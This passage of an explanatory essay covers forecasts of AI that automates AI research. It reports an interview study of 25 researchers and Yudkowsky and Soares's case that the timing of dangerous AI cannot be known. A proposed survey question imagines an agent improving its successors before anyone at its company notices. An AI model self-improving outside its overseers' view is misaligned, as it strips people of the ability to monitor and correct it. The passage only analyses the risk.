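Researchers inside AI companies said they had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments fail. Some also noted that people who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for these companies. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the possibility of an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. The split between company researchers and academics therefore doesn't show which side is right, because each group has relevant experience and a reason to be biased.

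Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This proportion can't be generalised to all AI researchers, because people who accept an invitation to take part are probably more interested in the subject than those who decline, and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues also used an AI model to classify some of the answers, and only one person developed the categories for the rest.

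Participants named milestones that would change their minds, which are more useful than dates because other people can check them. A doctoral student's milestone was an AI proposing a new approach to post-training and confirming that it worked on a model with about 30 billion weights. The agents in A-Evolve-Training have since post-trained a model of that size, but they improved on known methods rather than inventing a new approach. Another participant's milestone was an AI training a model with seven billion weights by itself, even unreliably.

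Outsiders might not find out when a company reaches such a milestone. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected internal use most often reasoned that a release would also help competitors. Those who expected a release mostly thought companies would need the revenue.

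None of the study's 14 questions covered whether a self-improving AI could arise by accident. The other forecasts in this section are about when an AI will have some ability, and they don't distinguish between planned and unintended AIs. This section therefore has no estimate of the probability or likely date of an unintended seed AI.

One researcher at a leading company objected to the all-or-nothing view that self-improvement doesn't exist until somebody tries it and gets it working. He expected it to develop much more gradually. If he is right, a seed AI is more likely to arise without anyone noticing, and even a forecaster who predicted the right year might not be able to tell that it had happened.

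A survey could fairly easily include a question about accidents. The question could describe a company that trains an agent for ordinary software work, and respondents could estimate the probability that within five years the agent improves its successors through several rounds before anyone at the company identifies what is happening. A separate question could cover a laboratory trying to automate its research. Without separate questions, a respondent who expects someone to build a seed AI on purpose might give the same answer as one who expects an accident.

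### Whether anyone can know the date

Yudkowsky now refuses to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, he and Soares argue that people can know a technology is coming without knowing when. When the physicist Leo Szilard helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first test was six years away. Yudkowsky and Soares think the timing of dangerous AI is similarly uncertain, and that it could take another ten years or follow a breakthrough tomorrow. They also see a strong chance that nobody will know until it is too late for governments to respond.

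Their other historical example is the aeroplane. In 1901 Wilbur Wright, discouraged by his failures, thought powered flight might take a thousand years. In October 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* suggested it might take one million to ten million years.

Both inventions arrived sooner than people could have known or expected. The Dartmouth proposal is an equally good example of one that took much longer than expected, so history supports uncertainty in both directions. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that governments can't wait for a reliable date before they prepare, but people can still estimate rough probabilities without one. A 10 per cent chance of a seed AI in the next two years justifies very different preparations from a one-in-a-thousand chance, and evidence such as METR's trend can move a person's estimate from one towards the other.
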